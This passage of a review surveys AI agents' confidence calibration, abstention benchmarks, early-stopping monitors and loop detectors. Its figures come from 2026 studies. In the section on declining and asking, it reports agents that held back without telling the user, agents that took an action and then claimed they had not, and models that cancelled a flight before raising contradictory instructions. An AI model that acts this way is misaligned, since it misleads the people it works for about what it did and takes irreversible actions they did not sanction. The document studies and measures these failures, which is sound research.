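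The exact form of the reward made little difference to AUROC in WebShop, where six forms gave values between 0.820 and 0.882. One of them was the absolute difference between c and Y, which rewards exaggeration. Exaggeration doesn't lower AUROC as long as the confidence estimates stay in the right order.

Hathidara then trained the agent live in ALFWorld with four variants of the reward. ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, while the task success rate stayed at about 20%. AUROC for the first three steps of each run rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% belonged to successful runs, up from 49%.

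Hathidara points out that much of the fall in ECE came from learning the base rate. Failed runs are long, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs. Training reduced the agent's average confidence from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that stated 5.7% at every step would have an ECE of about zero and a Brier score of 0.057 × 0.943 = 0.054. The trained agents had Brier scores between 0.044 and 0.054, so they were at best slightly better than that constant.

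Two of the variants also included a small bonus for avoiding extreme values, 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), which moves the best confidence to state slightly away from the true chance of success, p. With this bonus, the expected reward of the basic variant is highest at c = (p + 0.2)/1.4, so an agent certain to fail should state 14%. This may be why these two variants had average confidences of about 16% and the largest remaining calibration errors, 0.115 and 0.114.

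### Hard tasks and bad attempts

Pooled AUROC reflects task difficulty and run length as well as foresight, so Hathidara also limits which steps are compared. Comparing average confidence between tasks tests whether the agent recognises hard tasks, while comparing confidence in successful and failed attempts at the same task tests whether it can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

In the first three steps, the AUROC between tasks rose from 0.825 to between 0.848 and 0.897, although only one variant's gain was statistically significant. Hathidara had chosen the AUROC within tasks in advance as the main test. It was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 afterwards, and no variant improved it significantly. This test was weak because only 15 to 20 of the 128 tasks had both a success and a failure.

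The clearest change came at the first step, before the agent had received any feedback on its actions. In a check with random sampling switched off, the untrained agent stated exactly 50% confidence at this step on all 64 tasks. After training, the AUROC at this step was between 0.642 and 0.700. The agent had learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail. This helps in deciding which tasks to hand over to a person, but not in deciding when to abandon an attempt and start again.

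The TextWorld results are weak evidence of the second ability. Within-task AUROC rose by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three, both statistically significant gains, but it did not rise over whole runs. The trained agent's within-task AUROC still averaged only 0.506 over the first three steps, while a control agent that Hathidara rewarded just for stating its confidence in the right format averaged 0.517. Hathidara could not establish whether the gain came from the calibration reward or from the agent stating a confidence more consistently.

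### From a probability to a decision

Even a perfectly calibrated probability doesn't settle whether the agent should continue. That also depends on what success, failure and the alternatives are worth.

Suppose a success is worth 10 to the user, a failure costs 5 and handing the task to a person is worth 2. If the agent continues, the expected value is

10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5

This exceeds 2 only when p is above 7/15, or about 0.47. In general, if success has value G, failure has value −L and handing over has value H, the agent should continue when p > (H + L)/(G + L). If L is 50 instead of 5, perhaps because the agent would send confidential data to the wrong customer, the threshold rises to 52/60, or about 0.87.

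Suppose an agent states 77% confidence when its true success rate is 22%, the averages for Gemini 3 Pro's finished patches in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. At its stated confidence, continuing is worth 15 × 0.77 − 5 = 6.55, so it continues. The true expected value is 15 × 0.22 − 5 = −1.70. Handing over would have been worth 2, so overconfidence lowers the expected payoff by 3.70 per task.

Better calibration would remove that loss. If the agent stated 22% every time, it would hand over every task and earn 2 on each. To earn more, it would need discrimination, the ability to tell which tasks it would complete. If it could do this perfectly, it would attempt only those 22% of tasks, hand over the rest, and average 0.22 × 10 + 0.78 × 2 = 3.76 per task.

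*Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which studies models that can abandon their reasoning partway through, similarly sets the threshold at the value of the fallback. But that value can change during a run. Lin and colleagues argue that the decision should depend on whether a different action now would change the outcome, not just on how likely the run is to fail. They call the corresponding quantity the intervention advantage. After the failed test in the bug fix, for example, asking about the renewal date could still have saved the run. If nobody could complete a task, handing it over would gain little, however low the agent's confidence estimate.

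### Whether models act on their confidence

When Barkan and colleagues offered models programming contracts, the models accepted and declined work in line with the probabilities they stated. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) supports this, finding that internal confidence signals help cause a model's decision to abstain. It leaves open whether these signals have the same effect when models reason at length.

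In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to state their confidence before and after answering. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy, but the models did not consistently reason for longer when their confidence was low. This is compatible with the finding on contracts, because a model facing a contract has an explicit choice to make, while nobody asks it how long to reason.

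Cao and colleagues therefore built a harness that makes the choice for the model.

1. The model states how likely it is to solve the problem, without starting work on it.
2. It solves the problem, rates its confidence in the answer and gives a reason for the rating.
3. A small classifier, fitted to the model's results on 100 other problems, uses the two numbers to decide whether to accept the answer or try again.
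4. On a new attempt, the model sees its earlier answers, ratings and reasons but not its earlier reasoning, which might lead it to repeat a mistake.
5. If there are several attempts, a separate query compares their reasoning and picks one answer without seeing the ratings.

On 1,859 science, coding and visual reasoning questions, the harness raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 48.3% to 56.9% and the cost per question from 29 to 78 cents. Making four attempts at every question and combining them cost $1.42 per question and reached 53.7%. With the harness, accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on questions where the model had low confidence in its first answer, but fell from 67% to 64% where it had high confidence.

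How much of the gain came from the confidence signal is less clear. In a test on 100 questions, the full harness scored 47.0%, while retrying at random with the same average number of attempts scored 45.7%. The harness's 95% confidence interval ran from 37% to 57%, so the 1.3-point difference could be due to chance. Sonnet 4.6 was also the only one of the nine models whose confidence passed all of Cao and colleagues' checks for ranking and calibration.

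Sonnet's confidence was a better guide to which problems were hard than to which attempt was best. Its confidence ratings varied more than five times as much between problems as between attempts at the same problem, much as Hathidara found with the ALFWorld agent. Cao and colleagues had not yet tested the harness on agents, for which trying again can be harder because the first attempt may already have changed a database.

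Models can also persist when they should stop. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reports that models reason for longer on problems that take people longer, but also keep going on attempts that never reach a correct answer. The paper acknowledges that people and models may just expect different returns from further work.

Making a model respond more strongly to doubt isn't enough, because the doubt may be misplaced. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) tested models with 7 to 15 billion parameters and found that the confidence they stated while reasoning did not reflect their errors. When the researchers inserted a statement of low confidence, the models backtracked even if their reasoning so far was sound, and their performance fell substantially.

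### Declining and asking

Tests of whether agents hold back at the right times also need to penalise needless caution. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as a missing tool or a contradictory record, and the agent should complete one task and decline the other or ask about it. An agent that always acts and one that always refuses both score zero when graded by pair.

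Across 17 models, agents correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and 59.1% of those they should have declined or queried. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4% and was the only model that was better at declining or querying tasks than at completing them.

In runs where agents needed to hold back, they did so and explained why 59.9% of the time. In 19.7% of these runs they carried on as if nothing were wrong, and in 17.8% they held back without telling the user. In the remaining 2.6% they took the action and then claimed they hadn't. Seven models, for example, cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

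Missing information explains only some of these failures. When the problem emerged during the task, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had returned the evidence. Agents were also no more cautious when an action would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of those tasks and in 61.8% of tasks that only required a report. Under the threshold formula, an agent should be more cautious when failure would be worse. But many of these tasks test whether an agent notices a specific obstacle, so the results don't measure how it responds to a low stated probability.

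*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) found that explicitly allowing agents to quit made them substantially safer and only slightly less helpful, but called quitting a coarse way to handle ambiguity. In the bug fix, asking whether the contract should renew on 28 February or 1 March would have been better than quitting.

Agents often don't ask users for information they need. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate mobile phones, even the best agent obtained just 44.3% of the information available only from the user. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that coding agents that decide for themselves whether to ask often miss necessary questions, while a method that asks whenever sampled programs behave differently from one another asks many unnecessary ones.

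*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) penalises agents both for failing to ask necessary questions and for asking unnecessary ones. Its software and database tasks each contain three to five gaps that an agent discovers as it works. The score, Ask-F1, combines recall (the share of gaps the agent asks about) with precision (the share of its questions that were needed). Under the usual F1 formula, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), an agent that asks ten questions to cover all four gaps in a task scores 0.57, while one that asks only two questions, both necessary, scores 0.67. Reinforcement learning with a reward based on Ask-F1 improved recall, precision and the share of tasks completed, so agents can learn when to ask.

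### Stopping early

An agent's forecast can save computation if the harness acts on it. In *BAGEN* (2026), the harness stopped a run as soon as the agent predicted that it could not finish. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs but reduced the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 saved the most but also had the highest rate of needless stops, 6.6%.

An outside monitor can make the same decision. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models on excerpts from past coding runs, labelling each excerpt from a failed run as a case where the run should stop. The monitor first checks a new run at step 5 and then every three steps, reading the step number and the last three actions and results. It stops the run if the estimated risk of failure exceeds a threshold.

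Let g be the fraction of running costs that the stops save, m the cost of monitoring as a fraction of those costs, and r the fraction of successful runs that the monitor stops by mistake. Early stopping multiplies the cost per success by

(1 − g + m)/(1 − r)

Monitoring lowers the cost per success only if the share of running costs it saves is greater than the share it adds plus the share of successes it loses. Claude Opus 5 ranked runs better than any other monitor in the study, but on one set of tasks it saved 16.0% of running costs and added 44.9% for monitoring, so the cost per success rose by 34.7%. The study's small monitor cost far less.

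| Tasks | Agent | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped | Change in cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | +0.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.8% | 43.5% | −24.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.4% | 19.8% | −30.6% |

Liang and colleagues set the threshold to stop at most 5% of successful runs in a separate sample. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the monitor at that threshold stopped 27.8% of successful runs on SWE-bench Pro and 1.0% on the other benchmark. One likely reason is that successful runs were longer on SWE-bench Pro, which gave the monitor more chances to stop each one by mistake.

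The cost per success also makes lost successes look cheap. On SWE-bench Verified, the 425 Luna runs cost $28.44 in total. The monitor saved about $1.55 of that but lost three correct fixes, so it saved roughly 50 cents per lost fix. At about 9 cents per success, $1.55 would pay for some 17 other fixes, so the trade is worthwhile for someone with an endless supply of equally useful tasks, but not for a company that needs those three bugs fixed.

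Other monitors involve the same trade-off. In *Doomed from the Start* (2026), probes on a model's activations cut the tokens generated in TextCraft, a crafting game, by 60.2% when the target was to keep 90% of successful runs. Raising the target to 95% reduced the saving to 45.0%.

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a monitor that saved 14.6% to 20.4% of all tokens, depending on the agent, when set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. For the agent with the largest saving, a rule that looked only at a run's duration, not its contents, saved 11.4%, more than half as much. The paper also cites an analysis in which 54.9% of failing runs stayed close to a process known to work, so it pairs the monitor with a restart that can give the new attempt the old one's edits.

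## How programs and second models detect loops

Early-stopping monitors are trained on past runs to recognise failure. Loops are often easier to detect because the record of a run shows the agent repeating a step without gaining new information. An ordinary program can check for this without any training. The hard part is deciding how similar two steps must be to count as a repeat, because a loose rule interrupts useful work and a strict one misses loops whose steps vary slightly.

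### Matching calls and their results

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as looping when it repeats a tool call with the same arguments and gets the same observation. Its detector puts each call into a standard form, so that differences in formatting don't count, then pairs it with its observation and compares the pair with all earlier ones.

```
seen = empty set
for each step t in the run:
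    pair = (standard_form(call[t]), observation[t])
    if pair is in seen:
        mark step t as a looping action
    add pair to seen
```

A repeated call is a looping action only if it returns nothing new. A run with at least one looping action is a looping run, and the loop rate is the share of runs that are looping runs. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times without marking the one it had found as visited, so it got the same coordinates each time. The second and third searches are looping actions.

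The rule needs only one lookup per step and no model calls, but because it requires exact matches, it misses some loops and flags some useful repeats. Test programs often print how long they took, so "1 failed in 0.41 s" and "1 failed in 0.43 s" would count as different observations unless the detector removes such details. If an agent changes the renewal function, reruns the tests and gets the same failure, it learns that the change didn't work, yet the rule marks the rerun as a looping action. One looping action is therefore weak evidence that a run is stuck, and 15% of the looping runs by one small model, Qwen3-8B, still succeeded.

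### One trace, three rules

Coding harnesses often use other rules. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) hashes each call's tool name and arguments and keeps the 20 most recent hashes. It raises an alarm when any hash appears three times among them, whatever the calls returned. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents, raises an alarm after four consecutive steps with the same action and the same result.

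All three rules would detect the repeated test runs in steps 4 to 7 of the bug fix. The strict rule would first flag them at step 5, the sliding window at step 6 and the OpenHands rule at step 7.

The rules give different results in a less obvious case. Suppose an agent tries to replace a line in a file but gets the line's wording slightly wrong, so the edit changes nothing. Three times, it reads the file, tries the edit and runs a test. It then checks four times on a build job running on another machine. The table shows which steps each rule would flag if the harness recorded alarms without acting on them.

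| Steps | Action | Observation | Strict rule | Three in the last 20 calls | Four identical pairs in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Read, edit, test | File text, "line not found", "1 failed" | | | |
| 4–6 | Read, edit, test | The same | Flags all three | | |
| 7–9 | Read, edit, test | The same | Flags all three | Flags all three | |
| 10 | Check job | "Queued" | | | |
| 11 | Check job | "Building" | | | |
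| 12 | Check job | "Testing" | | Flags | |
| 13 | Check job | "Finished" | | Flags | |

The OpenHands rule misses the cycle, however many times it repeats, because no two neighbouring steps are alike. The sliding window catches the cycle in the third round but wrongly flags two of the job checks, each of which returned a new status. The strict rule catches the cycle a round earlier and doesn't flag the job checks. But it would have flagged the second check if the job had still been "queued", even though waiting might have been the right thing to do.

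A sliding window can also be too short to catch a long cycle. A fingerprint has to appear three times within this window's 20 calls, so the window can catch a cycle of up to nine different calls but not a longer one. The strict rule has no such limit because it compares each step with the whole run.

An advantage of ignoring observations is that the harness can stop a call before it runs. The strict rule needs the call's result, so if an agent sends the same email twice, the rule can flag the repeat only after the second email has gone out.

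The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) looks for consecutive calls with the same tool and arguments. On this trace, this rule would miss the cycle and, with a threshold of four or lower, wrongly flag the job checks. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) describes a detector with rules for several patterns, including a command that fails again in the same way, a recurring error, and rereading the same material without making an edit. Matching on the error alone can catch an agent that tries different commands and gets the same error each time, which the rule for identical calls would miss.

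### Warnings and approval pauses

In *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, the harness responds to the third matching call by skipping tool execution for that turn and adding a warning to the conversation that names the repeated call and suggests a different approach. If the agent makes the same call again, the harness pauses and asks the user whether to continue. The developers added this loop detection after watching agents repeatedly try to read a non-existent file. Their earlier limits on steps and consecutive reads reacted much later and couldn't distinguish identical calls from different uses of the same tool.

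In the trace above, a false alarm under this scheme would have made the harness skip the job check at step 12 and then stop at step 13 to wait for the user, even though the job had finished. A false alarm does less harm in *Same Model, Different Harness*, where the harness sends the model a message saying that the same attempt produced the same failure, then lets it continue.

Evidence on whether such messages work is limited. *RADAgent* (2026) describes an agent that runs a genetics analysis with an open model. When the model repeats a tool call, the harness sends a message telling it to write a summary. This happened 14 times in six sessions and ended the loop 12 times, but six sessions are too few to establish a rate. The paper also reports tests of the harness with scripts in place of the model. A script written to loop until it received a message stopped when the harness sent one, and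 a script that ignored messages ran until it reached the limit on calls. These tests show that the harness works as designed, but not how a real model responds.

### Near repeats on a screen

Some agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots and clicking. A stuck agent of this kind may click the same button at slightly different points, so exact matching can miss it. Lee and Choi (2026), in *CANDID*, built a looser detector for small models that run on the user's own hardware. It compares each action the agent proposes with the last five actions it took, and raises an alarm in any of these cases:

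- The agent proposes a click, and at least two of the last five actions were the same kind of click within 80 units of the new point. (The paper doesn't name the unit, which is presumably pixels.)
- It proposes to scroll or wait, and at least two of the last five actions did the same.
- It proposes to type text or press keys, and at least two of the last five actions match exactly.
- The model's previous two responses were identical, and a recent action was of the same type as the proposed one.
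- The latest actions form a repeating pattern of two to four actions, such as click, scroll, click, scroll. For this test, the detector looks back over eight actions.

These rules produce false alarms by design. An agent that ticks three boxes in a column, each 30 pixels below the last, will trigger one on the third box. Lee and Choi therefore add a second stage. The same local model is given the task, the current screenshot, the recent actions and the proposed action, and judges whether the agent is stuck. The prompt leaves out the rule's evidence to avoid biasing the answer. If the model confirms the loop, the harness samples four alternative actions, removes any that match the blocked pattern, and has the model choose among the rest.

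*TokenEconomizer* (2026) uses a similar method for coding agents. When a rule raises an alarm, a judge model reads a digest of the agent's last 24 actions. The digest lists commands, edited files and error signatures, but not file contents or the task. The judge's prompt instructs it not to report a loop if there is any sign of progress, such as failures that change between attempts. This trades more missed loops for fewer false alarms.

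Lee and Choi tested their method on 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, with up to 50 steps per task. With Qwen3-VL-8B, loop recovery raised the success rate from 32.8% to 34.8%. For the larger Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, they also added a check for premature claims that the task was finished. Success rose from 35.3% to 38.8%, and running time grew by 10%. When the larger model received only a written warning, its success rate was 37.0%. After such a warning, it repeated exactly the same action 61.5% of the time, a much worse response than RADAgent's.

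Lee and Choi also varied the detector's settings with the 8-billion-parameter model. When two similar actions were enough for an alarm instead of three, success fell to 33.0%, almost to the rate without the detector, probably because the harness was interrupting useful repetition. The highest success rate, 36.9%, came with a tolerance of zero, where two clicks match only if they land on exactly the same point. Lee and Choi attribute differences of this size to chance, and they ran each alternative setting only three times. Still, the results provide no evidence that matching nearby clicks helps.

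OSWorld doesn't label which steps are stuck, so Lee and Choi could not calculate a false-alarm rate. With the larger model, the harness started loop recovery in 26.6% of all steps, which seems high for a method meant to intervene rarely. These steps occurred in 192 tasks, of which 34 succeeded. That low success rate doesn't show that the alarms were correct, because hard tasks tend to make agents both repeat themselves and fail. Lee and Choi acknowledge that the detector may miss long or irregular cycles.

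### Restated plans

An agent can be stuck without repeating an action if it keeps returning to the same plan. AI safety institutes and other government bodies looked for both repeated actions and repeated plans in a joint test of agents published in January 2026. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how two models, called E and F, did on cybersecurity puzzles.

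One of their programs flagged an attempt if the agent called the same tool with identical arguments on at least three consecutive turns. Another flagged it if the agent's reasoning at two consecutive steps had a Jaccard similarity above 75%. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined.

| Attempts flagged | Model E | Model F |
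|---|---|---|
| Same call on three or more consecutive turns | 28.9% | 12.4% |
| Consecutive reasoning steps more than 75% similar | 55.3% | 3.6% |

In at least 26.4% of Model E's attempts, the similarity rule raised an alarm and the repeated-call rule didn't. Some of these may be stuck agents that a rule based on actions would miss, and others may be false alarms, since word overlap is only a rough measure of similarity in meaning. "Try the password admin on the login page of the server" and the same sentence with "guest" in place of "admin" share eight of ten distinct words, so they score 80% even though the agent is trying something new. "Run the renewal tests again and read the error" and "Execute the checks for renewal once more, then inspect the failure" describe the same plan but share only two of 16 distinct words, so they score 12.5%.

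The repeated-call rule can also flag useful repetition as a loop. Seah and colleagues' example of an unproductive loop is an agent that sent the input "HEAD NORTH" to a program three times. If the program was a text game, the agent may have been walking three squares north. Only the observations could show whether it was moving, and the rule ignores them.

In their example of repeated reasoning, the agent announced on two consecutive turns that it was giving up because the system didn't respond to its tool calls. The agent was stuck, but the cause may have been a fault in the test environment, in which case a warning to try another approach would be useless. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's on one of the two sets of puzzles.

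Seah and colleagues also had a language model scan transcripts for repetitive actions and for fixation on one approach. The model reported both behaviours much more often on hard tasks than on easy ones. They warn that the scans contain false positives and false negatives but don't say how many.

### Monitors that judge meaning

A language model can in principle recognise a repeated plan even when it is reworded. *The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) tested a language-model monitor and one that needs less compute, a probe on the agent's internal activations. The agent was Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, which wrote six steps of reasoning on problems such as the liar paradox and the design of an algorithm. It used no tools, so the test setting was quite different from that of a coding agent at work.

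In the first version, the same model reviewed the latest three steps in a separate query after every second step. It classified the agent as looping, drifting off topic, stuck or on track, and could add a few words of guidance to the agent's input. These queries took about 11% of the total running time. The probe, which added no measurable running time, averaged the activations at layer 28 over the last ten tokens and raised an alarm when the estimated probability of trouble passed 0.55.

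The probe's best AUROC was 0.840, but this came from 35 examples, only ten of them showing trouble. The language-model monitor had supplied the labels, so the score measures how well the probe reproduced those labels, which nobody had checked for accuracy. Khan and Khan chose layer 28 because it scored highest of four layers, and the others scored between 0.72 and 0.78. When they collected data again, only three of 32 examples showed trouble, too few to calculate an AUROC.

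Khan and Khan report that in early sessions, all on the liar paradox, the language-model monitor cut repetition by 52% to 62%, measured by word overlap between consecutive steps. In a later test with six tasks, the monitor had almost no average effect on repetition (+0.014 standard deviations). The probe reduced repetition by 0.646 standard deviations on average, but its effect varied greatly from task to task.

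Khan and Khan conclude that such monitors help most on open-ended tasks and those prone to loops, but their figures for the language-model monitor don't support this. Its effects on the quality of the reasoning in the two loop-prone tasks were +0.71 and −0.82, which average −0.06, but the paper's summary by type of task gives +0.37. The same model also graded the quality, and some of the paper's references have placeholder numbers. They call the work a feasibility study, and it doesn't establish that either monitor detects loops reliably.

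### Finding unbounded loops before a run

A model can get stuck in a loop only if the program around it keeps calling it. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for programs that could keep calling a model indefinitely. Their tool, IAL-Scan, reads an agent's code without running it.

1. It translates the code into a common description of its loops, model calls, tool calls, growing histories and limits. It covers eight agent frameworks, in which a loop may exist only as a link between two components and not as a visible loop in the code.
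2. It connects these elements in a graph and finds the closed paths, which the program could follow again and again.
3. It checks whether a firm limit, such as a maximum number of turns, covers each path that makes costly calls or keeps adding to the history. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a firm limit.
4. A language model, GPT-5.5, reviews the remaining candidates and discards those that turn out to be harmless.

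One program used a loop that called the model again whenever its last response had requested a tool, and added each web search to the history. The loop would normally end once the model stopped requesting searches, but nothing forced it to end. Another program prompted a model for a plan and retried without limit whenever the program couldn't read the answer.

IAL-Scan raised 74 alarms across 6,549 agent projects. Two of the researchers reviewed each alarm and confirmed 68, in 47 projects, so 8.1% were false. In those six cases, a limit existed in a place where the tool did not detect it, such as a framework's default settings. The researchers also reviewed alarms from two other methods based on language models and found seven real flaws that IAL-Scan had missed. There may be more that none of the methods found.

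For the 264 projects with at least one candidate, the analysis averaged 31 seconds and 4,200 tokens per project. Without the language model, it took under 4 seconds and kept all 68 real flaws, but also kept 272 false alarms. The language model also made the results less stable. In three runs on the same candidates, it kept 68, 64 and 60 of the real flaws.

Code analysis can't detect an agent that wastes its time within a limit. If the harness allows 50 steps, IAL-Scan will report no flaw, even if the agent spends all 50 repeating the read, edit and test cycle. A confirmed flaw means that a program could run without end, but many of these programs may never do so in practice.

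### Cost, missed loops and false alarms

The detectors differ widely in cost, and the cheaper ones are easier to understand when they go wrong.

| Detector | Cost | Loops it can miss | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | One lookup per step | Repeats with small changes in the call or result | Useful reruns, waiting for an unchanged job |
| Three matching calls in the last 20 | One lookup per step | Cycles of ten or more calls, reworded calls | Checks that return something new |
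| Four identical pairs in a row | One comparison per step | Any cycle of different actions | Waiting for an unchanged job |
| CANDID | 10% more time, including its check on completion | Long or irregular cycles | Clicks on neighbouring items, if the model wrongly confirms them |
| Similarity of reasoning | One text comparison per step | The same plan in other words | New attempts in similar words |
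| Language-model monitor (Khan and Khan) | About 11% of running time | Unknown | Unknown |
| Probe (Khan and Khan) | No measurable extra time, but needs labelled examples and access to activations | Unknown | Unknown |
| IAL-Scan | About 31 seconds per project, once | Lack of progress within a limit | Limits it fails to recognise |

Only the figures for IAL-Scan include a count of false alarms checked by people. Seah and colleagues report how often their rules fired, but not how often they were right. The descriptions of the coding harnesses' rules give thresholds without error rates. The strict rule defines every exact repeat as a loop, so the relevant figure is how many of those repeats were useful to the agent.

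These gaps matter because a detector that runs at every step has many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged 1% of steps, independently of one another, it would interrupt about 40% of 50-step runs at least once. To measure the rate of false alarms, people would have to label individual steps in a sample of runs, including successful ones, where a false alarm can do the most damage.

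## Why agents loop, whether they notice and what stops them

The most detailed evidence on why agents loop and what stops them comes from Chen and colleagues. They count a loop when an agent repeats a tool call and gets the same result. Their main test, CodeGym, turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves through a series of tool calls. They gave 300 of these tasks to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a limit of 30 turns per task.

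### How often agents loop

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so many harnesses use context compression, which replaces older parts of the history with a summary. Chen and colleagues' harness did this whenever the history passed 4,096 tokens. It kept the instructions, the task and the six most recent messages, and used the same model to summarise the rest. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history and 57.3% with compression. Lowering the threshold to 2,048 tokens raised the rate to 64.7%.

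Compression had a similar effect on a much stronger model. On the 139 tasks where Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs were long enough to trigger compression, its loop rate was 33.1% without compression and 61.9% with it. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, with rates of 44.0% without compression and 43.7% with it. The compression thresholds are very low for current models, many of which can read hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a commercial agent loops. The comparison between runs with and without compression is more informative.

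### Missing records and copied actions

To find out why compression matters, Chen and colleagues took 300 points in compressed runs where Qwen3-8B was about to choose its next action, and rebuilt its input with and without the record of the last completed call and its result. They sampled eight next actions from each version. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. The versions differed only in that record, so this is strong evidence that losing it causes repetition.

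The exact wording of the record hardly mattered. At 150 other points, where the agent had looped, it repeated the call in 15.3% of samples with the original record, 17.6% with a one-line note of the call and its result, and 43.3% with no record. In a further test, a note recording a call as proposed but not run had no effect.

A missing record can't fully explain the looping, because the agent also looped when it had its full history. Even under compression, the agent repeated a call that was still verbatim in its input in 25.2% of runs. In a further 32.1%, it repeated only calls that the harness had summarised. Compression therefore seems to cause loops beyond those that would have occurred anyway.

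Some of those may come from a small risk at every step. Full-history runs averaged about 12 steps. If an agent had an independent 3.3% chance of repeating itself at each of 12 steps, about a third of its runs would contain a repeat. The comparison is rough because the 3.3% covers only the most recent call, but it shows how an agent that nearly always uses its record correctly can still loop often.

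A long history can also encourage repetition, even though it records what the agent has already tried. Language models readily follow examples in their input, and an agent's input is full of its own earlier actions. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) finds that models attend strongly to their previous responses and imitate them, and that a longer history strengthens this imitation even when the situation is identical.

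Copying is a particular problem after a failed call. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models, 31% of failed actions were exact copies of an action that had already failed in the same run. Quoting the failed call back to the model made it more likely to repeat the call. Leaving the failed call out didn't help either, because the model then had the same input that had led to the failed call. This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that a record prevents repeats. The reason may be that their records included the result the agent wanted, whereas after an error message the agent still needs one.

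Models can also repeat themselves in their reasoning text, before taking any action. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested several open reasoning models on competition mathematics. All of them looped at low temperatures, where a model nearly always picks its most probable next token. Smaller models looped more than larger ones in the same family, and models trained to imitate a stronger one looped far more than the model they imitated. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports that the reasoning starts to repeat before the wording does, and that a model's activations can give early warning of some loops. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) summarises earlier work that traces such loops to a model avoiding a harder but correct step, and to self-reinforcing attention patterns.

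### Whether agents notice

In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents notice that they are stuck. They ran agents on simulated websites and used a script to find runs with repeated actions, then checked by hand that the websites weren't at fault. They froze each run after the third repetition, and some after the sixth, and gave the history to the model being tested. In one example, an agent looking for an order had clicked three times on a button that didn't exist.

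A judge model, o4-mini, then graded the tested model's reasoning and next action. It gave no credit if the tested model repeated the action without noticing, half credit if it did something else without mentioning the repetition, and full credit if it mentioned the repetition and changed course. The table shows percentages of cases. The last two columns are calculated from the published average scores, assuming half credit counts as 0.5 and full credit as 1.

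| Model | Repeated the action | Changed course only | Mentioned the repetition and changed course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23 | 5 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 31 | 11 | 58 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33 | 10 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33 | 11 | 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 7 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 17 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35 | 2 | 63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 | 11 | 54 |
| GPT-4o mini | 44 | 12 | 44 |
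| Llama 3.3 70B | 44 | 6 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59 | 3 | 38 |

Most models changed course in more than half of cases, and when they did, their reasoning usually mentioned the repetition. But even the best model repeated the useless action in nearly a quarter of cases. Model size made little difference within the Qwen family, and the newer Claude model did worse than the older one.

Small differences in the table mean little because the judge agreed with human graders on only 75.6% of a sample from the whole benchmark. The histories came from other models' runs, so the test measures whether a model notices repetition in a record it is given, which may differ from noticing its own. The scoring scheme also has no category for a model that mentions the repetition and then repeats the action anyway, which would be an example of the monitoring without control that Nelson and Narens described.

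More recent models can recover from loops on easy tasks. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), a model has to get from one Wikipedia article to another by following links, and it loops when it returns to an article it has already visited. Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13% of the easy tasks and recovered in 62% of those. On medium tasks, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B both looped 73% of the time, but Kimi recovered in 29% of those tasks and Llama in 17%. On hard tasks, Kimi visited its most-visited article an average of 6.2 times per run, and GPT-5 Nano visited its own 7.1 times. The paper treats recovery as evidence of loop awareness, and some of the models' reasoning supports this, but a model can also leave a loop by luck.

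### What happens when the harness intervenes

Chen and colleagues compared many remedies on Qwen3-8B, all with compression at 4,096 tokens.

| Remedy | Loop rate | Task success | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Summary with a ledger of past actions | 62.7% | 23.3% | 15.5 |
| Memory that retrieves earlier steps | 42.7% | 27.7% | 13.3 |
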